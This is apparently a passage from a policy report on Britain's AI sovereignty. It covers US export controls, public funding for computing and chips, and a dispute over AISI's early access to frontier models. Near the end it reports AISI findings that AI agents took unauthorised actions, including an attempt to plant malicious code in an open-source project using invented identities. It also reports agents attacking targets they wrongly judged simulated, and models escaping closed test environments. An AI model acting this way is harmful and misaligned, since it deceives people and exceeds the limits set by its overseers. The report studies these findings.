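No one can tell from the June episode how long a ban on Britain alone would last, even for popular models. The loudest complaints came from Americans who had lost access, and they would have had less reason to complain if only the British had lost it. People outside the negotiations also cannot tell how much the complaints influenced Commerce's decision to lift the controls, because Anthropic had made concessions by then.

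### How much leverage the order gives Washington

Others saw the order as a sign of how much power the United States gains over its allies by supplying all their models, cloud services and chips. Many customers use Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a British company that loses the model often depends on another American company for a replacement. RUSI concluded that Washington can cut allies off from a frontier model overnight. Key compared this dependence with Britain's reliance on American support for Trident, its nuclear weapons system, but said AI could be worse because Washington might lock Britain out of it altogether.

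The US government might also restrict Chinese open-weight models, the main alternative to American ones. According to the University of Surrey, it has reportedly considered limiting their use in the United States. If it asked allies to do the same and they agreed, it would control both Britain's main supply and its fallback.

The June order is strong evidence that Washington can cut off British users, but weak evidence that it can use this power to change British policy. Washington made demands of Anthropic, which gave American officials more access to its work, but asked nothing of Britain. Other developers noticed, and two weeks after the order OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the American government's request, without an export order. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, a senior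 Pentagon official, was still making that argument in October.

Threatening Britain would hurt the United States more than disciplining one company would. American developers would lose British customers, and customers elsewhere would wonder whether they were next. Some would move to Chinese models that Washington cannot switch off. Chatham House also warned that unpredictable controls are bad for investors, when two of the leading developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. These consequences make a long ban on an ally unlikely, but they would do less to deter a short ban, or a ban on a restricted model with only a handful of British users.

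Washington may not need to make the threat openly. In 2025 British ministers seem to have postponed their AI bill partly because of what they expected the Trump administration to do. They now also have to consider that it could cut off British users' access to a model, and that a request for an exemption might fail. *Locked in*, by the think tank IPPR, already describes the loss of critical systems as "a realistic possibility" for Britain. A minister who accepts that assessment will be more cautious about any rule that American officials dislike, even though the only ban so far lasted 18 days and did little damage.

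## From July 2026: the programme for sovereign capability and its critics

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, about three weeks after Fable 5 returned. He immediately abolished the department that ran AI policy, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. Burnham moved science and innovation to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, and online safety to the culture department. AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister would lead the overall strategy.

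Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister and became the first to attend cabinet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, suggested that people would read the changes as a bet that AI policy belongs nearer the centre of government. Others thought Burnham had split responsibility for it too widely. Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, pointed out that three departments now held parts of it, according to Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Ball doubted how much of it Narayan would oversee from day to day. One consultant told Ball that he didn't expect to get any work done with the government before September or October, while officials changed jobs and offices. The dispute with Washington over testing began in September.

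The move did not give AISI new powers, better access to models, or the independence from ministers that Peter Kyle had promised in 2024. The same reorganisation did set up an arm's-length agency, but for services such as civil service pensions, security vetting and government cars.

Burnham also inherited a programme meant to make Britain less dependent on foreign AI. Starmer's government had designed nearly all of it before the American order of June.

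### What the government is buying

The programme goes back to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which had 50 actions. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that ministers had met 38 of them. That count measures activity more than independence, since the government can complete an action by launching a scholarship or choosing a site for data centres.

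The main sums since then are these:

| Programme | Public money | What it buys | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | £2 billion | Twenty times the public computing capacity of early 2025 | By 2030 |
| Sovereign AI Fund | Up to £500 million, plus £60 million from the 2026 Budget | Shares in British start-ups, research funding and other support | From April 2026 |
| Hardware plan: supercomputer | £750 million, including £400 million for specialised chips | A national AI machine that combines several kinds of chip | In use in 2030 |
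| Hardware plan: venture fund | Up to £150 million | Investment in British chip companies | After legal checks |
| Hardware plan: research and security | £138 million | Chip prototypes, testing and more secure designs | Over several stages of development |
| Hardware plan: skills | £80 million | Bursaries, doctoral training and school outreach | Bursaries rise until 2027–28 |

The rows may overlap, because the new supercomputer will join the same public network that the £2 billion is expanding.

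That network, the AI Research Resource, gives researchers and start-ups free computing time. It includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which the government switched on in July 2025, and the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge machine six times as powerful, according to techUK's *UK AI Innovation boost as government invests £36m* (2026).

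Public machines matter because Britain controls little of the computing on its soil. The country hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Foreign companies own or control much of the rest, and the University of Oxford warns that the servers could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

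#### The Sovereign AI Fund

The fund works like a venture capital firm. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reported at the fund's launch that it generally invested £5 million to £10 million at a time. The fund's chair, James Wise, said it would back companies it considers national priorities "on commercial terms". If the fund spent the whole £500 million that way, it could buy 50 to 100 stakes. But it also has a £282 million offer for research and development, and if that comes out of the same £500 million, £218 million is left for shares.

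The fund's first investment was in Callosum, whose software makes different kinds of chip work together, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Six other companies received computing time. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) reported that in May the fund added Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing new learning algorithms, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company. Later investments include Potential Sciences, which uses AI in chemistry, and the defence company Agon.

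Computing time may be worth more to a young company than the money. The fund offers each start-up up to a million hours on a graphics processor, equal to about 114 chips running day and night for a year. This is useful for a specialised model but far too little for a frontier one. According to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), the fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million hours in its first three months, and the government doubled the amount available.

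The fund's stakes give the state little control. In November it joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a British chip designer. The round valued Fractile at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the fund kept to its usual maximum of £10 million, it owns at most 0.2% of the company. CapitalG, which Alphabet owns, also invested in the round. Isomorphic Labs has even closer ties to Alphabet, which founded it. The government did not disclose its share when Agon raised $70 million, according to Wraight's *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (2026).

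A small shareholder could not normally stop an American company from buying Fractile, but ministers could block the takeover under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 if it threatened national security. That law did not exist when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Using it against an American buyer would anger Washington and might frighten off other investors, so here too Britain has a legal power it might not want to use.

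#### The hardware plan

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, published the £1.1 billion hardware plan on 8 June, four days before the American order. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) describes the money as "public and private investment", but the sums it lists, about £1.12 billion in total, all appear to be public money. Ministers had already announced £100 million of the chip purchases, and only £45 million of the £80 million for skills was new.

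The plan's most unusual tool is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't fully exist yet if it meets an agreed specification. A new chip company often can't sell to large customers until it has shown that its chips work at scale, which it can't do without a large customer. The government therefore promised to spend £150 million on new chips for running AI models, with another £250 million for specialised chips later. British companies can compete for this money, but the plan does not reserve it for them.

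The venture fund is less obviously sovereign, because Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm, will run it. That may well be sensible, since Playground knows the industry and few British investors have comparable experience. But it means an American firm will choose which British chip companies get up to £150 million from a British state bank.

#### The 2026 Budget

In October, Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, promised more than £700 million for AI (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). Only £60 million of it went to the Sovereign AI Fund. AISI received an extra £120 million, which pays for more staff and tests but gives it no right to see a model.

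One item shows that the government finds it hard to do without American developers. Healey promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In the same announcement, Narayan said that Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". If Washington cut off access to the models, the credits would be worthless until it restored access.

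The Budget also cut every department's capital spending by a further 1% from 2027–28 to 2029–30 to help pay for defence, bringing the total cut in those years to 2%, as Coe (2026) explained in *The Budget*. Reynolds had already told MPs that part of the defence money had to come from DSIT's old budget. The government has to build its supercomputer during the years of the cut. A 2% cut need not delay the project, but there is now more competition for the money to build it.

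### What the money would have done in June

Microsoft plans about $170 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about $466 million a day. At the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026), the whole British hardware plan is worth $1.47 billion, which Microsoft spends in just over three days. Spread evenly over the four years to 2030, the plan would provide less each year than Microsoft spends in one day. Adding the £2 billion for public computing and the Sovereign AI Fund, and ignoring any overlap, brings the British total to between ten and eleven days of Microsoft's spending.

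The comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft builds data centres around the world to rent out, while Britain is trying to support research and a few industries. Still, it shows why ministers don't talk about matching American companies.

A better test is what each programme could have done for British users between 12 June and 1 July, when Fable 5 was offline.

| Programme | Position in June 2026 | What it could have supplied |
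|---|---|---|
| Public supercomputers | Isambard-AI and Dawn were running | Computing time for open-weight models, mainly for researchers and start-ups |
| Sovereign AI Fund | Two months old | A few specialised products, but no general substitute |
| Hardware plan | Days old | Nothing |
| AI Growth Zones | Mostly still in development | Nothing, because Anthropic had withdrawn the model itself |

The closest thing to a substitute was probably Cosine, one of the start-ups that received computing time. It makes coding tools for defence and regulated industries that run entirely on the customer's own computers. A bank that already had these tools could have kept using them, but they would not have replaced Fable 5 for most work other than coding.

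Finishing the programme would do little to help Britain if Washington withdrew a model in 2031. Britain would have more machines to run other models, perhaps with British chips inside them, but it would still lack the withdrawn model. The hardware plan protects Britain better against losing cloud services or chips, which so far has not happened.

The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* nonetheless called the June order "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event" and presented the hardware plan as part of the remedy. Its authors work at the centre that runs Isambard-AI and benefits directly from spending on public supercomputers. They are right that someone else "holds the off switch" when Britain rents its AI from abroad, but a supercomputer due in 2030 does not stop others from cutting Britain off.

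### What would losing frontier models cost?

In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had asked the business department for an urgent assessment of how losing access to frontier models would harm British consumers and businesses. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026) said that officials expected to finish within weeks. Lumenova sells software for managing AI risks and gains from worry about them, but here it was only summarising the newspaper's report. No estimate appears to have become public by early December.

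The figure would depend heavily on what officials assumed. The damage in June was small because British customers lost two very new models and could go back to older ones. Losing all American models for a year would do much more damage, because companies would also have to replace the many products built on them.

The estimate sets a rough limit on how much independence is worth buying. If, for illustration, an 18-day ban cost Britain £500 million and ministers expected one every ten years, the expected loss would be £50 million a year, much less than the roughly £275 million a year that the hardware plan costs. Ministers would then have to justify the plan by the jobs and growth it might bring. If a ban cost £5 billion, the expected loss would be £500 million a year, and the plan could pay for itself as insurance only if it prevented more than half of the damage.

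In July the Commons science committee had made the broader request that the government decide where Britain must own a capability, where it can collaborate, and where access through a partner is enough, according to eWeek. Chi Onwurah, the chair, said that without "a realistic plan" Britain might lose access "at the whim of its partners". In effect she was asking how much dependence is acceptable, and for which uses. A cost estimate would help ministers answer, but they would still have to choose how much risk to accept.

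### Five ways to reduce the dependence

Britain has five main options, and could combine them. The costs of the first and fourth are rough judgements, because the government has not published a plan for either.

| Option | Cost to Britain | Delay | Who Britain would still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British frontier model | Probably billions of pounds a year | Several years | Foreign chip designers and factories |
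| Open-weight models as a fallback | Computers and staff to run them | Weeks or months | Mostly Chinese developers for new versions |
| Control of specialised parts of the supply chain | £1.1 billion so far | Until about 2030 or later | American developers for frontier models |
| A joint project with other middle powers | A share of several billion pounds | Many years | The partners, as well as chip suppliers |
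| Contracts that guarantee access | Little money, but perhaps political concessions | Months | The American government's willingness to keep its word |

#### A British frontier model

Narayan ruled out large public spending on a frontier language model when MPs questioned him on 8 July. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) reports that he preferred areas such as drug discovery, new materials and "world models", which learn how physical surroundings behave. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) reports that two of the university's academics, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, agree with him, considering direct competition with the United States and China "all but impossible".

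A frontier model would probably cost less than Microsoft's capital spending suggests, since much of that spending goes on serving customers. Chinese developers have also come close to the frontier with fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Britain might be able to afford a model several months behind the frontier, but open-weight models of that standard are already free. The best reason to build one would be that officials could trust it, because they would know who had made it and how. That might justify a smaller model for defence or intelligence work, but hardly a national effort to rival ChatGPT.

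The Sovereign AI Fund has placed a much cheaper bet on Ineffable Intelligence. If the next big advance comes from a new way of learning instead of more computing power, a British company could reach the frontier without matching American budgets. The bet is unlikely to succeed, and even if it does, the company could still sell itself to a foreign buyer.

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the quickest protection. On 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general tests, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

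Open-weight models are a good fallback for ordinary work, but a worse one for the security work that worries ministers most. A three-month lag would hardly matter to an office that uses AI to summarise documents, but a six-month lag would matter a great deal to a team defending a bank, because an attacker with a newer model could find flaws that the team's own model misses.

They also need preparation. A hospital can download a model in hours, but it needs computers to run it, staff who know how, and time to test it with its own software. If it starts preparing only after a ban, it will compete with everyone else for chips and engineers.

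The best of these models are Chinese. A department can run a Chinese model on British computers without sending the developer any data, but nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden weaknesses. A cautious department could choose Ergo instead and accept being another three months behind. Ergo might be its only choice if Washington later asked its allies to avoid Chinese models, as the Surrey researchers fear.

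Britain could reduce this problem by contributing to open models itself. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) proposed linking the development of such models to public supercomputers and to institutions that would use them. That would be a better use of Isambard-AI during an outage than anything now planned. But the government would have to set aside capacity in advance, and researchers already want more than is available.

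#### Specialised parts of the supply chain

The government has chosen this option. Kendall wrote in the hardware plan that Britain would not "replicate every part of global supply chains" but would seek strength in the areas that matter most. She had noted in a speech at the defence think tank RUSI that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

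Narayan described the strategy to MPs as a ladder with three steps. Britain would first get enough of what it cannot make, such as Nvidia's chips, then find more than one supplier, and finally build its own products in a few chosen areas, including chips for running AI models. If other countries came to need those products, Britain would gain some bargaining power.

The second step is weaker than it sounds because the three alternatives to Nvidia that Narayan named, Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, are also American. He said he had courted them along with British chip companies. Buying from the American companies would protect Britain against a shortage or a price rise at Nvidia, but the same US export control could stop them all.

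The third step depends on Britain being willing to withhold what it makes. Arm, the Cambridge company whose designs are in most smartphones and many data centres, is the nearest thing Britain has to an indispensable supplier. British law already allows export controls, but Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm, its shares trade in New York, and many of its biggest customers are American. If ministers cut those customers off to regain access to Fable 5, they would damage the country's most valuable company, and the customers would start looking for other designs. Such leverage might make Washington more reluctant to impose a long ban, but using it would be a disproportionate response to one that lasted 18 days.

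#### Joint projects with other middle powers

No single middle power can easily afford a frontier developer, but several together might. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the fear that Washington might deny access to GPS was enough to persuade Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. They meant this as a warning to the United States that unexplained restrictions lead allies to duplicate its technology.

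Galileo is also a warning to Britain. It began service in 2016 after well over a decade of work, while frontier models change every few months. Britain helped to pay for it, then lost access to its secure signal after leaving the European Union. A joint AI project could similarly leave Britain dependent on its partners' goodwill, and it would probably still run on American chips.

A smaller project would be easier. Several governments could share the cost of testing open-weight models, or keep a common reserve of computing for emergencies. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a brief from Cambridge University's AI programme, ai@cam, calls a similar idea "shared sovereignty". It argues that partnerships should build lasting skills at home instead of only providing access today. The agreements Kyle signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 would mostly not meet that standard.

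#### Contracts that guarantee access

An ordinary contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company could not lawfully serve its British customers, whatever it had promised. informationmatters, in *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, blamed the outage on "a dependency no UK contract can negotiate away". It counted a further twelve days' delay when OpenAI held back its next models at the US government's request.

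Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend guarantees between governments. An American promise to exempt Britain from future controls would at least bind the government that imposes them. But American presidents can usually find a national security reason to set aside an executive agreement, and Washington suspended the 2025 technology deal less than three months after it was made. Britain would probably also have to make concessions in return, most obviously on its digital services tax and online safety rules. Those concessions could reduce the independence that the guarantee was meant to protect.

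Their other main recommendation is to run frontier models on computers in Britain, to protect against a "foreign kill switch". A copy already running there would be much harder to switch off than a service that reaches Britain over the internet. Getting a copy would be difficult, because developers guard their models' parameters, which would give a thief the whole product. Sending parameters abroad also looks far more like an ordinary export than answering a question online does, so the Commerce Department would have a better legal case for stopping it. OpenAI's paused Stargate UK project would have brought the computers to Britain, but a data centre that OpenAI still controlled would not have given Britain its own copy.

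### How much dependence is acceptable?

The strongest language comes from people who want much more spending on British suppliers, though hardly anyone argues that Britain should make everything itself. Woollacott (2026) reported in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* that the trade body UKAI has called for a sovereign AI action plan to stop Britain from becoming a "vassal state". Charlotte Wilson of the cybersecurity company Check Point called the government's funding announcements "piecemeal" and wanted the defence budget to cover a plan for building British AI.

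UKAI represents more than 270 British AI businesses that would compete for the money, and Check Point sells security products. UKAI also welcomed Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration, and both positions suit its members. Its argument still deserves an answer, because a country that never buys from its own companies will have none to turn to in a crisis. Koopman (2026) reported a similar warning to Narayan in October, in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*.

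Supporters of managed interdependence argue that Britain should accept dependence where losing access would be tolerable and spend its money where it would not. Onwurah's committee, Narayan and the Surrey researchers all hold some version of this view. It is the most sensible of the three positions, but vague enough to describe almost any policy. It becomes a strategy only when ministers say which uses belong in which group, and they had not done so when the committee asked in July.

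There is also a case for simply buying the best AI available. Narayan himself made part of this case when he told MPs that settling for less than the frontier would mean "very significant compromises" in security, for example in defence. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* quotes Tristan Shortland, of the IT company Infinity Group, as saying that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". Using a worse British product every day could easily leave the country worse off than losing access to a better American one for 18 days. Infinity Group supplies technology to businesses, so Shortland has an interest here as well.

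Woodward and Rogoyski support this case in one respect. They argue that a pound spent on basic security now protects critical infrastructure better than a pound spent on training an advanced model, because most known attacks still exploit old flaws and default passwords. Fixing these doesn't depend on access to any model.

Always buying the best makes each purchase harder to avoid than the last. Mike Bracken, who founded the Government Digital Service, told Koopman that "institutions rarely lose sovereignty in a crisis" but give it up through a series of reasonable decisions. A department that has used one supplier for five years may no longer employ anyone who could replace that supplier.

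British ownership would not solve every problem. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) warn that Labour's approach could strengthen technology monopolies. They want wider public access to AI, independent research and different forms of ownership. The US government would find it harder to cut off a British company's services, but a British company with a monopoly could still overcharge the NHS.

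Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, which advises organisations on AI, told SC Media UK that a business could have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" if it ran its own systems but still needed foreign companies for the most capable models. Operational sovereignty is probably enough for most British organisations. A council whose chatbot goes offline can use an older model or take enquiries by telephone. The government could require important public services to keep such a fallback ready and practise using it. This would cost far less than a new supercomputer and could start next year.

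AISI is the main exception, because open-weight and British models cannot replace the unreleased American models it tests.

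## September 2026: Washington asks to review models before British testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. The arrangement had still looked secure that summer. Sandle reported for Reuters that Narayan described AISI's early access as Britain's window into frontier AI development.

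Anthropic said only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, and that it was working with the US government to give others access. It did not explain why AISI, which had tested earlier versions, had to wait. British officials feared American developers were turning protectionist to align with the Trump administration, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In public, the Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

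### What the White House asked for

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

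The September reports describe this as a request, though some later accounts call it an order or a ban. AISI could still have a model once the Americans had finished with it, but that might be too late to test it before release.

It is less clear which models the White House meant. Kelly connected the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. But Politico's story appeared two days later, when those models were already on sale, so the request was either older than the story or mainly about future models. The administration official's description of it as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" suggests that it was older.

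If so, the policy had not stopped AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and rates as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra early enough for AISI to test it after them.

The official gave two reasons. One was that "they're American companies". The other, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), was that American systems should be secure before the companies shared the models with allies. "Systems" could mean American computer networks, which officials would want to repair before more people had a powerful hacking tool. It could also mean the AI models, whose safeguards officials would want to check. If it means the models, this is a poor argument for keeping AISI out, because finding holes in safeguards is one of the things AISI does best.

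Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, but said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York two days before the story appeared. Downing Street seems to have made no public reply to it.

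### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately confirm the report. Butcher (2026) added in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change followed private lobbying by Narayan and also covered Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind had ever stopped sharing its models.

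The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counted from Politico's story to the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least 40 days, because Anthropic had released it on 1 September. The reversal allows developers to share their models with AISI again, but nobody has promised that they will.

Lobbying may not have been the main cause. Between the two stories Trump signed an accord with the leading AI companies, and on 9 October his AI task force said developers must report security incidents. The administration was getting more information from the companies itself, so it may have worried less about what Britain saw. Britain does not appear to have kept quiet in return for the reversal, since Narayan gave a speech the next day in which he was due to warn that developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

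### The American system behind the request

The American government had wanted to see models first since at least the spring. In early May officials were discussing a review process that would give the government first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that at about the same time the Commerce Department's testing centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed several developers on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The order was also to give intelligence agencies a part in reviewing models.

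Trump signed the order on 2 June. RUSI gives its title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Under the order's voluntary process, developers share a model with the government 30 days before broad release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Chatham House says the period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying shortened it.

In practice, the process soon became less voluntary than the text described. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in late June, and OpenAI complied, although its executives said the promised framework did not exist yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

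In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the list of partners who could use their most restricted models (cited in The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

Officials and technology executives met on 4 August to settle the details of the review. It applies only to closed models, which developers keep under their own control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Leaving out open-weight models is odd, because those are the ones developers cannot recall. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework. AISI therefore had to plan around a review whose length and rules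 were not public, and outsiders could not check whether the framework gave allies any role.

The accord of 29 September includes internal and external reviews of the companies' technology, and Trump presented it as a way for them to police themselves, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. More outside checking should also make the models safer for British users. But a company's auditor works for the company, and British ministers would learn only what the company or the American government decided to pass on.

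The testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also has closer ties to the White House than before. AP wrote in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). This might speed up decisions, but it also makes it easier for political staff to influence what the centre tests or whom it tells.

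None of this gave the September request legal force. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* made the same point about an earlier White House intervention over who could use Mythos, arguing that the government had no specific authority to block a model's deployment and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. By September refusing looked riskier, because the administration had already taken two of Anthropic's models offline, and the company had lost 18 days of sales of its newest model under the June export order. Neither government used a law to decide who tested first, so Anthropic had to choose whether to disappoint AISI or the administration.

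### How going second shortens the tests

Going second matters because developers have strong commercial reasons not to wait for both governments. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September, and a company that postponed a launch so that AISI could finish testing would give its rivals time.

Suppose a developer hands over a model 30 days before a fixed release date, AISI needs three days to set up its tests, and the developer needs a week to fix a serious flaw. The 30 days come from the June order, and the other two figures are assumptions.

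| When AISI gets the model | Days of testing before release | Days in which a finding could still lead to a fix |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the Americans | 27 | 20 |
| After a 10-day American review | 17 | 10 |
| After a 20-day American review | 7 | 0 |
| After a 30-day American review | 0 | 0 |

A ten-day wait takes away about a third of AISI's testing time, but half of the time when its findings are most useful. After a 20-day review, AISI could still test the model for a week and warn ministers about it, but the developer would have to either postpone the launch or release the model with any serious flaw AISI found. If the order had kept the 90-day period, the same review would have left AISI 67 days. The lobbying that shortened the period also made it much harder to fit in a second tester.

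In September only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so AISI might still examine it before any British organisation received it. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on the same day, and the two share one underlying model (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI could test Fable 5.1 as a customer, which would show how well its safeguards worked but not everything the model could do for someone who got past them.

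### What AISI might not be told

Testers who start later may also get less access. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it did not offer to customers, and internal information about security. The researchers also worked with early versions of its safeguards and data from its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

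This material saves testers a lot of time. A tester who knows how a classifier works can aim at its weak points instead of finding them by trial and error. Testers can also use early versions to tell whether a problem is new or one the developer has already tried and failed to fix. The voluntary agreements allow a developer to meet a promise of "access" by giving AISI a week with the finished model and none of this material, though nothing suggests that any company has done so.

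The American review would also produce findings that Britain might want. Under the agreement of April 2024, CAISI could tell AISI about a dangerous ability directly, unless the finding was classified or the developer's confidentiality terms forbade it. The developer could also tell AISI, if American officials did not object. Or the finding might reach ministers through the British intelligence agencies, which have shared secrets with their American counterparts for decades, though AISI's researchers might then be unable to use it.

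British findings reach Washington more easily. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tells developers what it has found so that they can fix it, and the largest developers now have agreements with CAISSI. AISI also lists informing allied governments among its tasks.

If the Americans always tested first, the worst results would be the ones Britain was most likely to miss. If CAISI found something alarming and the developer shelved the model, AISI might never receive the model or learn why it was shelved. If the developer fixed the flaw, AISI would test the fixed version and might not think to check whether the fix had worked.

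### What AISI offers in return

AISI's main asset is that developers and American officials learn from its work. In April it tested the preview version of Mythos on a simulated computer network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate.

A later evaluation, in July, was more revealing. AISI ran hacking tests on AI agents with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off and access to the real internet. Ticong reports that researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. In one case an agent tried to slip malicious code into a genuine open-source project, and invented false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found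 no real-world harm. AISI said the setup did not reflect commercial use.

AISI then investigated why the model had behaved like this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, observed the model and questioned it about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who belonged to the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

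A developer might dismiss a model's bad behaviour in a simulation because the model seemed to recognise that the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, since a model can mistake a real situation for a simulation.

The incident partly weakened Britain's case, because AISI had connected the agents to the internet and an American official could reasonably ask whether its laboratory was a safe place for an unreleased model. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. The pause may partly explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic's references to coordinating with the US government suggest that Washington was the bigger reason. American developers also had containment failures that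 summer. In four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, its models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed.

Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.1 show why outsiders would have liked to test it early. The company found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. The drop could reflect a large improvement, or the newer model could have been better at recognising a simulation. AISI knew the older model's failures as well as anyone outside Anthropic, but could not check Anthropic's figures before release.

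### Does expertise give Britain bargaining power?

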